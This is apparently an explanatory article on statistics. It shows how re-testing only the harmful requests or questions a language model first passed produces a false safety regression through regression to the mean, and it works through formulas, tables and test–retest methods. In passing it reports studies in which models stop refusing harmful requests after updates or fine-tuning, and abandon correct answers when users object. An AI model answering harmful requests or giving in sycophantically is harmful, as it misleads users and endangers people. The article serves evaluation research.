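# Measuring safety regressions on test items chosen because the model first passed them

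## What a safety regression is and why test items get filtered

A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour after some change. For example, a model that used to refuse requests for help with crimes might start to answer some of them after an update. The word "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means that a feature that worked in one version of a program fails in the next. Developers look for regressions by running the same tests before and after a change.

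Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a language model, once each, and the model refuses 900. The team sets aside the other 100 because the model already fails on them. It then updates the model, resends the 900, and reports every request the updated model answers as a safety regression caused by the update. But the old model refused some of the 900 by chance and would have answered them on another try, so resending them would have produced failures even without the update. The old model also answered some of the other 100 by chance and would usually refuse them, but the team doesn't see this because it never resends those requests.

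### Why one request can get two different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Sure" has 0.1, about one reply in ten will open with "Sure", and the rest of the reply tends to be consistent with that opening. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Raising it evens them out, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

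Even with greedy decoding, a model can give different outputs for the same request, though in principle the output should be the same every time. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, generate one greedy answer per question from each model and treat the resulting labels as deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to how servers handle traffic. Computers round when they add (with three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250), and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism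 in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the chips as causes. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Many testers can no longer set the temperature. Xu and Wu note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature setting, and Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave it out.

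A test case does not have a fixed result, although traditional software testing assumes that a test that passed will pass again if the program is unchanged. An item is one test case, such as a harmful request that the model should refuse or a question with a known answer. A run is one output on that item, judged pass or fail. An item's pass probability, p, is the share of runs that would pass if the item were run very many times under fixed conditions. We cannot observe p directly, so Xu and Wu estimate it by running each item 50 times on each model. They point out that a single change from correct to incorrect between two versions may be only sampling noise.

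For many items, p is so close to 0 or 1 that chance barely affects the result. Xu and Wu ran items from public benchmarks ten times on each of three models, looking for items that at least one model got right between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Only 7 to 27 percent of items qualified in widely used tests of knowledge and instruction following, such as GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Some harmful requests are borderline too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four fairly small models, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of draws). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests changed label at least once. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, so a single run would have had about an even chance of being labeled a refusal.

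### What the judge contributes

Labels like these come from a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output passes, and they depend heavily on which judge is used. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on prompts and defences against them, describes several. A general-purpose model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the output without the original request and prints 1 if it is potentially harmful and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained for the purpose reads the output alongside a description of the harmful behaviour, and its instructions exclude mere discussion of the subject. The crudest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal" and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one. It would therefore pass a reply that gives full instructions and mentions in passing that they are illegal.

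Human annotators also disagree on some replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a set of 400 replies that three annotators had sorted into failed, partial and successful attacks. Their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable, but borderline replies could still be labeled either way. Larsen found that the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 items on which one model's label changed at temperature 0. An item's p therefore reflects variation in the judge as well as in the model, and a "lucky pass" may be a reply that another judge would have failed.

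### Where testers keep only the passes

Selection for initial success means keeping only the test items a model passed in a first run and measuring later failures on those items. Researchers do this when they compare model versions, alter or attack a prompt, or test how a model responds when a user disagrees with its answer.

Version comparisons usually use the negative flip rate, which Sheng and Lu define as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Keeping only the items the old model got right can leave a small sample. On HumanEval, between 43 and 125 of the 164 programming problems remained for each pair of versions, and the new model failed 10 to 17 of those. With counts that small, a few passes that the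 old model could not repeat would affect the rate, though greedy decoding should keep such passes rare. The same calculation works for safety if refusals replace correct answers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) instead compares how often each release refuses overall. The updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

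When the prompt changes and the model stays the same, the filter usually keeps requests that the model refused in their plain form. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), a typical case, the model refused 93.65 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the researchers attacked only those. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026), a study of attacks on a model's internal workings, also keeps harmful prompts that its source model refused, but it takes the unusual and good precaution of evaluating an unfiltered set as well, to show how much the filter matters. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) keeps examples where the model refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one. It collects these as training material, so no failure rate depends on the filter.

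The conversational setting concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A model answers a factual question, the user objects, and the tester records whether the model abandons its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one "regressive sycophancy". In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study first answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with 11 objections of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted every change to a wrong answer as sycophantic. One training stage raised the rate for OLMo-3-7B from 12 to 32 percent. The model can still read its first answer when it gives its second, which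 may well make it steadier than if it met the question afresh, so the role of luck is harder to guess here than in the other settings.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a stricter filter in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer and the model adopts it. They need these cases to find which parts of the network carry the user's opinion. A sycophancy rate computed on these questions would be 100 percent by construction.

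Filtering makes sense because only an item that the model first passed can show a regression or a successful attack. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* explains that some requests get a harmful answer without any modification, so including them would credit the attack with successes it did not cause. Averages over all items can also hide losses. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Xu and Wu measured a gain of 7.3 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, yet the newer model did reliably worse on 6 percent of them. To see those losses, testers have to look at items that the model used to pass. The problem is how they identify these items, since an item that passed once may pass only some of the time.

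### Galton's heights and the blood-pressure clinic

Statisticians have known about this problem since the nineteenth century and call it regression to the mean. Items picked for an extreme first result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. The term is unrelated to the programmers' use of "regression".

The name goes back to 1886, when Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged the heights of each pair of parents. The general average was 68¼ inches, and children deviated from it by about two-thirds as much as their parents did, so parents three inches above it had children who averaged two inches above it. Galton thought this happened because children inherit partly from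 remote ancestors, who are ordinary on the whole and whose contribution dilutes that of exceptional parents.

But Galton noticed the same pattern in reverse in the same table. The parents of an exceptionally tall man deviate from the mean, on average, only a third as much as he does, even though sons don't influence their parents' height. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, concludes that the effect is statistical, not genetic. Whenever two measurements agree imperfectly, the cases that stand out on one will on average stand out less on the other, whichever comes first.

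Senn's second example closely resembles the team with its 900 refusals. He simulates two diastolic blood pressure measurements (the lower figure in a reading) for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between. The average is close to 90 both times. But a clinic that calls back only the 285 people whose first reading was high, at 95 or more, would see their average fall by more than 2 points, and some of them would now count as healthy. If the clinic had given them sugar pills, the pills would seem to have worked. The clinic would miss the people whose readings went from normal to high, because they are among the 715 it did not call back.

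Real patients behave in much the same way. *Screening for cardiovascular disease risk and subsequent management* cites a study in Tanzania in which only half of the people with high blood pressure on a first reading still had it at a fourth visit several weeks later, without treatment. Regression to the mean doesn't explain all of that drop, because nervousness in front of a doctor also raises readings. Medical costs don't have that complication. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) followed chronically ill members of a health plan through two years in which no programme for their diseases was running. The most expensive fifth cost about $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year, depending on the disease, and about $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. A programme aimed at those patients could have claimed credit for the whole saving. Some researchers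 now routinely guard against this. *Routine versus standardized blood pressure measurements* excluded readings taken after a screening examination, because people with a high result had often gone back for another measurement soon afterwards and scored lower.

Pass-or-fail tests are an especially clear case. The filter keeps the items the model passed and removes those it failed, so the only change a retest can show is from pass to fail.

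### Real losses and unrepeated luck

A real regression on an item means that its pass probability after the change under test, p′, is lower than its pass probability before, p. One example is a request that the old model refuses 99 times in 100 and the updated model refuses 30 times in 100. There is no regression on a request that both models refuse 80 times in 100, but that request will probably pass the first run and enter the filtered set, and it then has a one in five chance of failing the next run. Both requests may be recorded as a pass followed by a fail. The apparent decline is the share of initially passed items that fail the second run, so it includes both real regressions and chance failures.

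Sometimes the real part of a measured regression is so large that the part due to luck doesn't matter. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that after five models were further trained on harmful examples, the probability that a reply opened with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The researchers measured the probability itself, and the drop is far too large for a few unlucky draws to explain. Smaller drops, such as a few percent of refusals lost after an ordinary update, could be mostly luck.

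Real changes in a model and regression to the mean often occur together. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that accuracy mostly fell on items where the old version had scored high and mostly rose on items where it had scored low, as regression to the mean would predict. But Llama 3.1 also got worse at physics as a whole and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. Regression to the mean explains these changes poorly, because the score for a whole subject includes the items the old version failed and so isn't inflated by selecting lucky passes.

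## How choosing initially passed items creates a false decline

Suppose someone tosses 1,000 fair coins, keeps those that land heads and tosses them again. All the kept coins landed heads the first time, but only about half will the second time, so they seem to have become much less likely to land heads. *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect* (Wilson, 2016) uses this example to introduce regression to the mean for yes-or-no results.

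Most test items have a pass probability near 0 or 1, so an item that passed once will probably pass again. The false decline comes from the other items. Its expected size depends only on the average pass rate, μ, and the single-run reliability, ρ, which is the correlation across items between two single runs under unchanged conditions.

### The decline when nothing changes

A tester runs every item twice under the same conditions. If the runs are independent once p is fixed, an item passes both with probability p × p, or p². Averaging over all items, the share that pass the first run is μ and the share that pass both is E[p²], where E[ ] means the average over items. So among the items that passed the first run, the share that pass again is

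E[p²] / μ

When the same model is retested, the expected pass rate on the selected items is at least μ, the mean pass rate across all items, because more reliable items are more likely to be selected. An item with pass probability p = 0.9 is three times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.3. But the expected pass rate is below 1 if any item passes only some of the time.

To bring in ρ, score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The product of an item's two scores is 1 only if it passes both runs, so the covariance between the runs is E[p²] − μ². That is also the variance of p across items, Var(p). The variance of a single run's scores is μ(1 − μ). A correlation is the covariance divided by the variance (when both runs have the same variance), which gives

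ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

It follows that E[p²] = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing by μ gives the pass rate of the selected items on the second run, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false decline:

second-run pass rate = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

false decline = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

If all items have the same p, as the coins do, ρ is 0 and the second-run pass rate falls to μ. If every item always repeats its result, ρ is 1 and there is no false decline.

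For example, take 1,000 items with μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6. These numbers are invented for illustration. The false decline is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percent, and the expected results of the two runs are:

| | Passed second run | Failed second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first run | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Failed first run | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model passes 900 items in each run. A tester who re-runs only the 900 items that passed the first time sees 36 failures but misses the 36 items that changed from fail to pass. The two groups are equal in size on average because an item with pass probability p is as likely to pass and then fail as to fail and then pass, with probability p(1 − p) in each case.

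A larger test doesn't remove the false decline. With 1,000 items, the number of false failures would usually be between 24 and 48. With 100,000, it would be very close to 4 percent of the selected items, so the tester would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion. The drop happens only once, because only the first run determined which items were selected. If the tester ran the same 900 items a third time, about 864 would again pass.

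### Whether the runs are independent

The derivation assumes that runs are independent once p is fixed. This is a standard assumption in work on repeated runs. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) describe a benchmark as a set of questions, each with its own chance of a correct answer, and treat every run as an independent draw. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same assumption to predict how often at least one of several attempts at a question will succeed.

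Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, point out two ways this assumption could fail, though they did not monitor for either. A provider might store replies and send the same one again. Lucky passes would then repeat, and the tester would find a smaller decline and overestimate ρ. A provider might also alter its system between the runs, which would change p and introduce a real difference that the tester didn't intend. Conversations break the assumption more plainly, because the second answer isn't a fresh attempt.

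### How large the false decline is for real models

Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and submitted the programs to the problem site's own judge. Their results are detailed enough to calculate a false decline for each model, which they did not publish. The last column below gives these calculated declines. These figures may differ slightly from those calculated using the rounded values of μ and ρ.

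| Model | μ | ρ | False decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.65 | 16.1 points |

The table includes the smallest and largest of the 16 false declines, and the median is about 8 points. Qwen-Turbo has the smallest false decline, although it solves the fewest problems of these four, because it nearly always gets the same result when a problem is repeated, whether right or wrong. On average, 79.7 percent of problems got the same verdict on all five runs, so around a fifth of the problems produce nearly all of the effect. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that chance variation would probably be greater at the higher temperatures common in this kind of work.

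The size of the false decline depends heavily on the kind of test. Zhang and colleagues ran four models 50 times per question at a temperature of 0.7. Most questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, had a p near 0 or 1, while values on harder reasoning tests were spread across the whole range. Calculated from their standard errors, the false decline would be about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K and nearly 50 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

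Larsen's data put an upper limit on the false decline for refusals. At each temperature, Larsen ran every request five times and recorded the share of runs that got the request's most common label. The remaining share, averaged over requests, is at least as large as the proportion of requests that a model refuses on one run but not on the next. Dividing this average by each model's overall refusal rate gives a false decline of at most about 2 to 4 points at temperature 0 and about 5 to 9 points at temperature 1, depending on the model. Some of that is noise from the judge.

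The effect is concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label for 89 percent of Larsen's requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The effect also depends on whether the tester counts partial answers as passes or failures. When Larsen used three labels, an average of 24.9 percent of requests changed label at least once. The average was 17.8 percent when partial answers counted as full answers and 11.4 percent when they counted as refusals.

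The false decline is negligible if p is very near 0 or 1 for almost all items. Even if ρ is unknown, the false decline can't exceed 1 − μ under independence, because ρ can't be negative. If a model passes 99.5 percent of items on the first run, the false decline is at most half a percentage point. The diffusion model that refused 93.65 percent of AdvBench requests could show a false decline of up to 6.35 points on one new run. That would matter for a weak attack, but hardly at all for one that succeeds most of the time.

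### When the model does change

Now suppose the tester changes something between the runs, such as the model version, so that each item has a pass probability p before and p′ after. An item passes both runs with probability p × p′, so the apparent decline is 1 − E[pp′]/μ. The covariance between the old and new probabilities, Cov(p, p′), equals E[pp′] − μμ′. Substituting it and rearranging gives an exact sum of three terms:

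apparent decline = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) + [Var(p) − Cov(p, p′)]/μ + (μ − μ′)

The term (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) is the same false decline as before. The term μ − μ′ is the fall in the average pass rate over all items, including those the filter removed. The remaining term, [Var(p) − Cov(p, p′)]/μ, comes from uneven real changes, where pass rates rise on some items and fall on others.

Uneven changes across items can produce an apparent decline even if the average stays the same. In the earlier example, μ = μ′ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6. If p and p′ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, Var(p) is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 and the covariance is 0.8 × 0.054 = 0.0432. The variance minus the covariance, divided by μ, is 0.012, or 1.2 points. The apparent decline is then 4.0 + 1.2 + 0 = 5.2 points, or about 47 of the 900 selected items. About 47 of the 100 items that first failed now pass, so the model does as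 well as before on the whole set.

The 1.2 points are a real regression on the selected items, because the uneven term and the average term add up to the average real fall in pass probability on those items. This regression could matter a lot if the lost refusals concern especially dangerous requests. But it doesn't show that the update made the model less safe overall, because the model improved by just as much on the items outside the filter.

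*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) provides an unusually clean example because run-to-run noise played no part. Schröder trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print, and tested it on 2,340 new programs. The tests used greedy decoding, and the original model gave identical results when tested twice. The first round of training raised average accuracy only slightly, from 8.3 to 8.7 percent. But accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the programs the original model had predicted correctly and rose by 3.8 points on those it had missed. A tester who used only the first group would have seen only the decline. The decomposition, calculated from these figures, attributes 0 points of that decline to noise, 37.5 to uneven change and −0.4 to the change in the average.

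Schröder also retrained models on exactly the same data with a different random seed. The retrained models had almost the same average accuracy as the originals, but they missed roughly one in seven of the programs that the originals had got right. These differences between finished models are real, and they should matter to a company that ships one of the models. But the training data did not cause them, because the data were identical. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method damages safety should therefore count this variation as noise too, even though re-running one finished model would never reveal it.

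The uneven term can also be negative. Suppose p falls from 0.6 to 0.5 on half of the items and rises from 0.9 to 1.0 on the other half, so the average stays at 0.75. Without the change, 22 percent of the selected items would have failed the second run. With it, only 20 percent fail, even though half of all items got worse. This happens when a change widens the gap in pass rates between reliable and unreliable items. An apparent decline no larger than the false decline is therefore weak evidence that no items got worse.

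### Requiring several passes

A tester could try to exclude lucky passes by running each item K times and keeping only those that pass every time. We can't calculate how well this works from μ and ρ alone, because it depends on how p is distributed across items. A common model for p is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. When both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most items near 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits this distribution to language models' counts of successes and attempts.

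The parameters follow from μ and ρ, by a conversion that *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* uses for medical trials:

a = μ(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1)

For μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, a is 0.6 and b is about 0.067. Each pass adds 1 to a among the items that remain, so after K passes in K runs they follow a beta distribution with parameters a + K and b. Their average chance of failing the next run is

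false decline after K passes = b / (a + b + K)

For the example with 1,000 items, this gives:

| Passes required (K) | Items left | False decline | Expected false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4.0% | 36 |
| 3 | 842 | 1.8% | 15 |
| 5 | 815 | 1.2% | 10 |
| 10 | 779 | 0.6% | 5 |

Most of the benefit of requiring repeated passes comes from the first few runs. An item with p = 0.5 has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five times in a row, so the filter soon removes nearly all such items. But an item with p = 0.95 passes all five runs 77 percent of the time, so items like that stay in the set for a long time, each with a 5 percent chance of failing the next run. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, under a beta distribution, the share of problems that a model fails on all k attempts shrinks only as a power of k. If we swap passes and failures, the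 share of items that pass all K runs shrinks in proportion to K to the power −b for large K, which is very slow when b is 0.067.

These numbers depend on the beta distribution, but the K = 1 result does not. If about 6 percent of items never pass and the others each pass 96 percent of the time, μ is still 0.90 and ρ is still 0.6. But the false decline is 4 percent whether the tester requires one pass or a hundred, because all the items that can pass are equally unreliable. The same is true of the coins: about 31 of the 1,000 would land heads five times in a row, and half of those would land tails on the next toss. At the other extreme, if 16 percent of items pass 36 percent of the time and the rest always pass, μ and ρ are unchanged, but requiring three passes cuts the false decline to about 0.5 percent. Requiring more passes never increases the false decline, but the size of any reduction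 depends on how the items' pass rates are distributed.

Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that the beta distribution is a reasonable approximation. When they fitted it to each model's five runs, it predicted the share of problems passed on all five to within 1 point on average. Assuming the same p for every problem gave errors of about 34 points. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the prediction is about the same problems and runs that they used for the fit.

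### Items chosen because the model failed them

Keeping only the items that failed the first run creates a false improvement in the same way. The share of them that pass the second run is E[p(1 − p)]/(1 − μ), which equals μ(1 − ρ). In the example this is 36 percent, compared with a false decline of 4 percent among the items that passed. The number of flips is 36 in both cases, but only 100 items failed the first run. A team that retrains a model on the requests it failed to refuse, then retests it on the same requests, could see a big improvement even if the training did nothing.

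Schröder encountered a similar effect with an earlier exam, which consisted of 889 programs that the original model had missed in four sampled attempts. With greedy decoding, the original model got 12 of them right. After one round of training, the four resulting models got between 92 and 131 right, an apparent gain of 9 to 13 percentage points. On a new exam that did not depend on the original model's answers, the gain from that round was 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schröder concluded that the earlier gain was largely due to how the first exam was constructed. Later rounds did raise accuracy on the new exam, to 16.7 percent.

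Some well-known benchmarks choose questions this way on purpose. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. This is a sensible way to build a hard exam, but it removes questions those models got right by luck and keeps questions they got wrong by bad luck, so they should do slightly better on a second run even if they haven't improved. If the models could rarely answer the proposed questions, μ is small and so is the effect. With μ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, for instance, the effect would be 2 points.

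### Earlier results for yes-or-no data

Most statistical work on regression to the mean concerns continuous measurements such as blood pressure, and in 2016 Wilson found very little on other kinds of data. *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution* (2019) covers the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, such as 7 passes in 10 runs. It shows that the correlation between the first and second measurement can be negative, and that regression to the mean is then more severe. The formula (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) also gives a larger false decline when ρ is negative. With μ = 0.90 and ρ = −0.1, the decline would be 11 percent, more than the overall failure rate of 10 percent. The correlation can't be negative if runs are independent given p. Something would have to make later results differ from earlier ones, such as an instruction not to repeat earlier answers.

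Khan, in *Quantification and Estimation of Regression to The Mean for Bivariate Distributions*, reports two further results for binomial data. Approximations based on the normal distribution (the bell curve) or the Poisson distribution (used for counts of rare events) underestimate regression to the mean, so a tester who used a formula from blood-pressure research would correct too little. Subtracting it from the total change also gives a biased estimate of the intervention's effect, because the error in a binomial measurement depends on the true value. For a pass-or-fail item, the amount of chance variation is p(1 − p), which changes with p. The example with a 5.2-point decline has a related problem. Subtracting the 4.0 points of noise leaves a decline of 1.2 points, which is correct for the selected items but not for the whole set, where the average change was zero.

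*Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) comes closest to model testing because it lets the probability of success vary between subjects, as p varies between items.

The effect can be large outside AI. Wilson examined a study of women at risk of HIV that enrolled only those who reported unprotected sex in the previous six months. A year later, the share reporting it had fallen by 19 percentage points. Wilson estimated that taking part in the study had only a minor effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and that regression to the mean could explain the rest of the fall. Answers to other questions, such as whether a participant worried about having enough food, were largely unrelated to the enrolment criterion and showed little regression. Likewise, a tester who selects items on one measure and reports another should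 expect a larger false change the more closely the two are related. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies a similar problem that arises when researchers analyse only correct answers to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached them.

Wilson also considered a beta-binomial model, and found that it could not separate regression to the mean from a real effect without at least one more baseline measurement. The 5.2-point decline could be 4.0 points of noise and 1.2 points of real decline if ρ is 0.6, or all noise if ρ is 0.48. One run before the update and one run of the selected items after it would look the same in both cases, so the tester needs more runs of the old model to tell them apart.

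## Measuring how much results vary when nothing has changed

A tester can measure the false decline directly by running the old model on the same items more than once and counting how often the results differ. Psychologists call this a test–retest study, though they repeat the test on people rather than items. They might give a questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, to check that each person gets a similar score.

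### How to run the study

The study needs the full set of items, including those that failed their first run, because μ and ρ describe the whole set. Dropping the failures would introduce the selection error that the study is meant to measure. All settings must also stay the same between runs, including the model version, temperature, instructions, maximum reply length and judge.

Each run should start a new conversation and use a new random seed. Reusing a seed repeats the sequence of random draws, so two runs could agree even if the model is unreliable. Reusing stored replies would have the same effect. Broadwater (2026) guarded against this in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* by confirming that every prompt had 100 separate samples at each temperature, with no duplicates.

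Two runs per item are enough to estimate ρ, because ρ describes pairs of runs. For 1,000 items with μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, the true false decline is 4 percent, and an estimate from two runs would usually be within about 0.9 points of that. A few more runs improve the estimate, but the gain soon becomes small. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares three and six identical reruns of safety judges, and its estimates of chance variation differ by at most 0.4 points. Estimating the pass probability of a single item takes far more runs. An item that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 times in a row.

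The judge shouldn't know which run an output came from, and a simple way to ensure this is to shuffle the outputs from all runs and have the judge label them together under fixed instructions. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how much a late change to the instructions can matter. After Claude Opus 5 had labeled 900 replies to jailbreak attempts, Bin Safi settled some unclear cases, such as a reply that explains how to protect card data when the request was how to steal it. These rulings, together with a reconciliation of separate labeling sessions, raised the share of the same replies counted as non-refusals from 42.3 to 58.7 percent. If a team made such rulings between two runs, it would see a large safety regression in a model that hadn't changed.

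### What can vary between runs

At ordinary temperatures, results vary partly because tokens are drawn at random. At temperature 0, rounding differences can still change the output when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that so far reads "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can put "butter" ahead.

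For most tokens, the model's top two options aren't close in probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that numerical noise barely changed probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, accordingly treats temperature 0 as limiting variation to the few items where two options are almost equally likely. It doesn't claim that its runs are exactly repeatable.

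*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers at temperature 0 diverged even when requests were sent one at a time to remove the effect of other users' traffic. The cause was prefix caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. A test–retest study sends the same prompts repeatedly, so the first run may be calculated slightly differently from the later ones. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

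Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for an earlier version by Thinking Machines. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that LMSYS ran its speed tests with prefix caching off, so its figure excludes any effect on the cache.

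Exact repeatability is useful for finding bugs, but it can mislead a tester about how many results will flip after an update. If the old model gives identical outputs twice, the measured ρ is 1 and the predicted false decline is zero. But an update slightly changes nearly every token probability, so close calls can flip even if the new model is just as safe on average, and ρ = 1 doesn't show how many will.

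Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI includes a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help users notice when it has changed its system between runs. The judge also adds variation, as does rephrasing the requests or the judge's instructions.

### Which variation to include

A model's ρ depends on what the tester allows to vary. The test–retest study should vary everything that differs between the two measurements in the real comparison, except the change under test. If the comparison uses temperature 1, the study should too. If the tester ran the old model in March and will run the new one in June through a provider's servers, two runs on the same afternoon in March would miss anything the provider changed between March and June.

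Leaving out a source of variation makes the estimated ρ too high and the estimated false decline too small, so the tester blames the update for noise. Including a source that doesn't belong has the opposite effect, so the tester may dismiss a real regression as noise. For example, the study should paraphrase requests only if the real comparison also changes their wording incidentally.

Sometimes it is easier to remove a difference between two measurements than to measure its effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that rewording a judge prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of tested cases. A team that has reworded its judge prompt since the first measurement can remove this difference by having the judge relabel the old outputs with the new prompt. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* added six reruns, it also collected three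 new reruns at the same time, because the provider might have changed the models since the original tests.

The formula for the false decline uses the old model's ρ. A value from another version may be wrong, especially if the versions had different safety training. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, can reduce sampling variation.

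### Working through a table

Suppose a tester runs 200 items twice under the same conditions and gets these invented results:

| | Passed run 2 | Failed run 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed run 1 | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| Failed run 1 | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The flip rate is the share of items whose result changed, which here is (14 + 10)/200, or 12 percent. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between tests, because few results can change when a model passes nearly every item in both runs.

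The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two runs when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. For a two-by-two table, we multiply the two cells where the runs agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (150 × 26 − 14 × 10) / √(164 × 36 × 160 × 40) = 3,760 / 6,147 = 0.61

Cohen's kappa, κ, starts from the share of items on which the runs agree, which is 176/200, or 0.88. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the results of the two runs were unrelated, both would pass an item with probability 0.82 × 0.80 and both would fail it with probability 0.18 × 0.20, which adds up to 0.692. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

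κ = (0.88 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.61

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in results that comes from lasting differences between items. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on psychological tests, defines it as the variance between individuals divided by that variance plus the error variance. For pass-or-fail items, the variance between items is Var(p) and the error variance is the average of p(1 − p). They add up to μ(1 − μ), so the ICC equals ρ. Half the flip rate, 0.06, estimates the average of p(1 − p). The pass rate over both runs is 0.81, so

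ICC = 1 − 0.06 / (0.81 × 0.19) = 0.61

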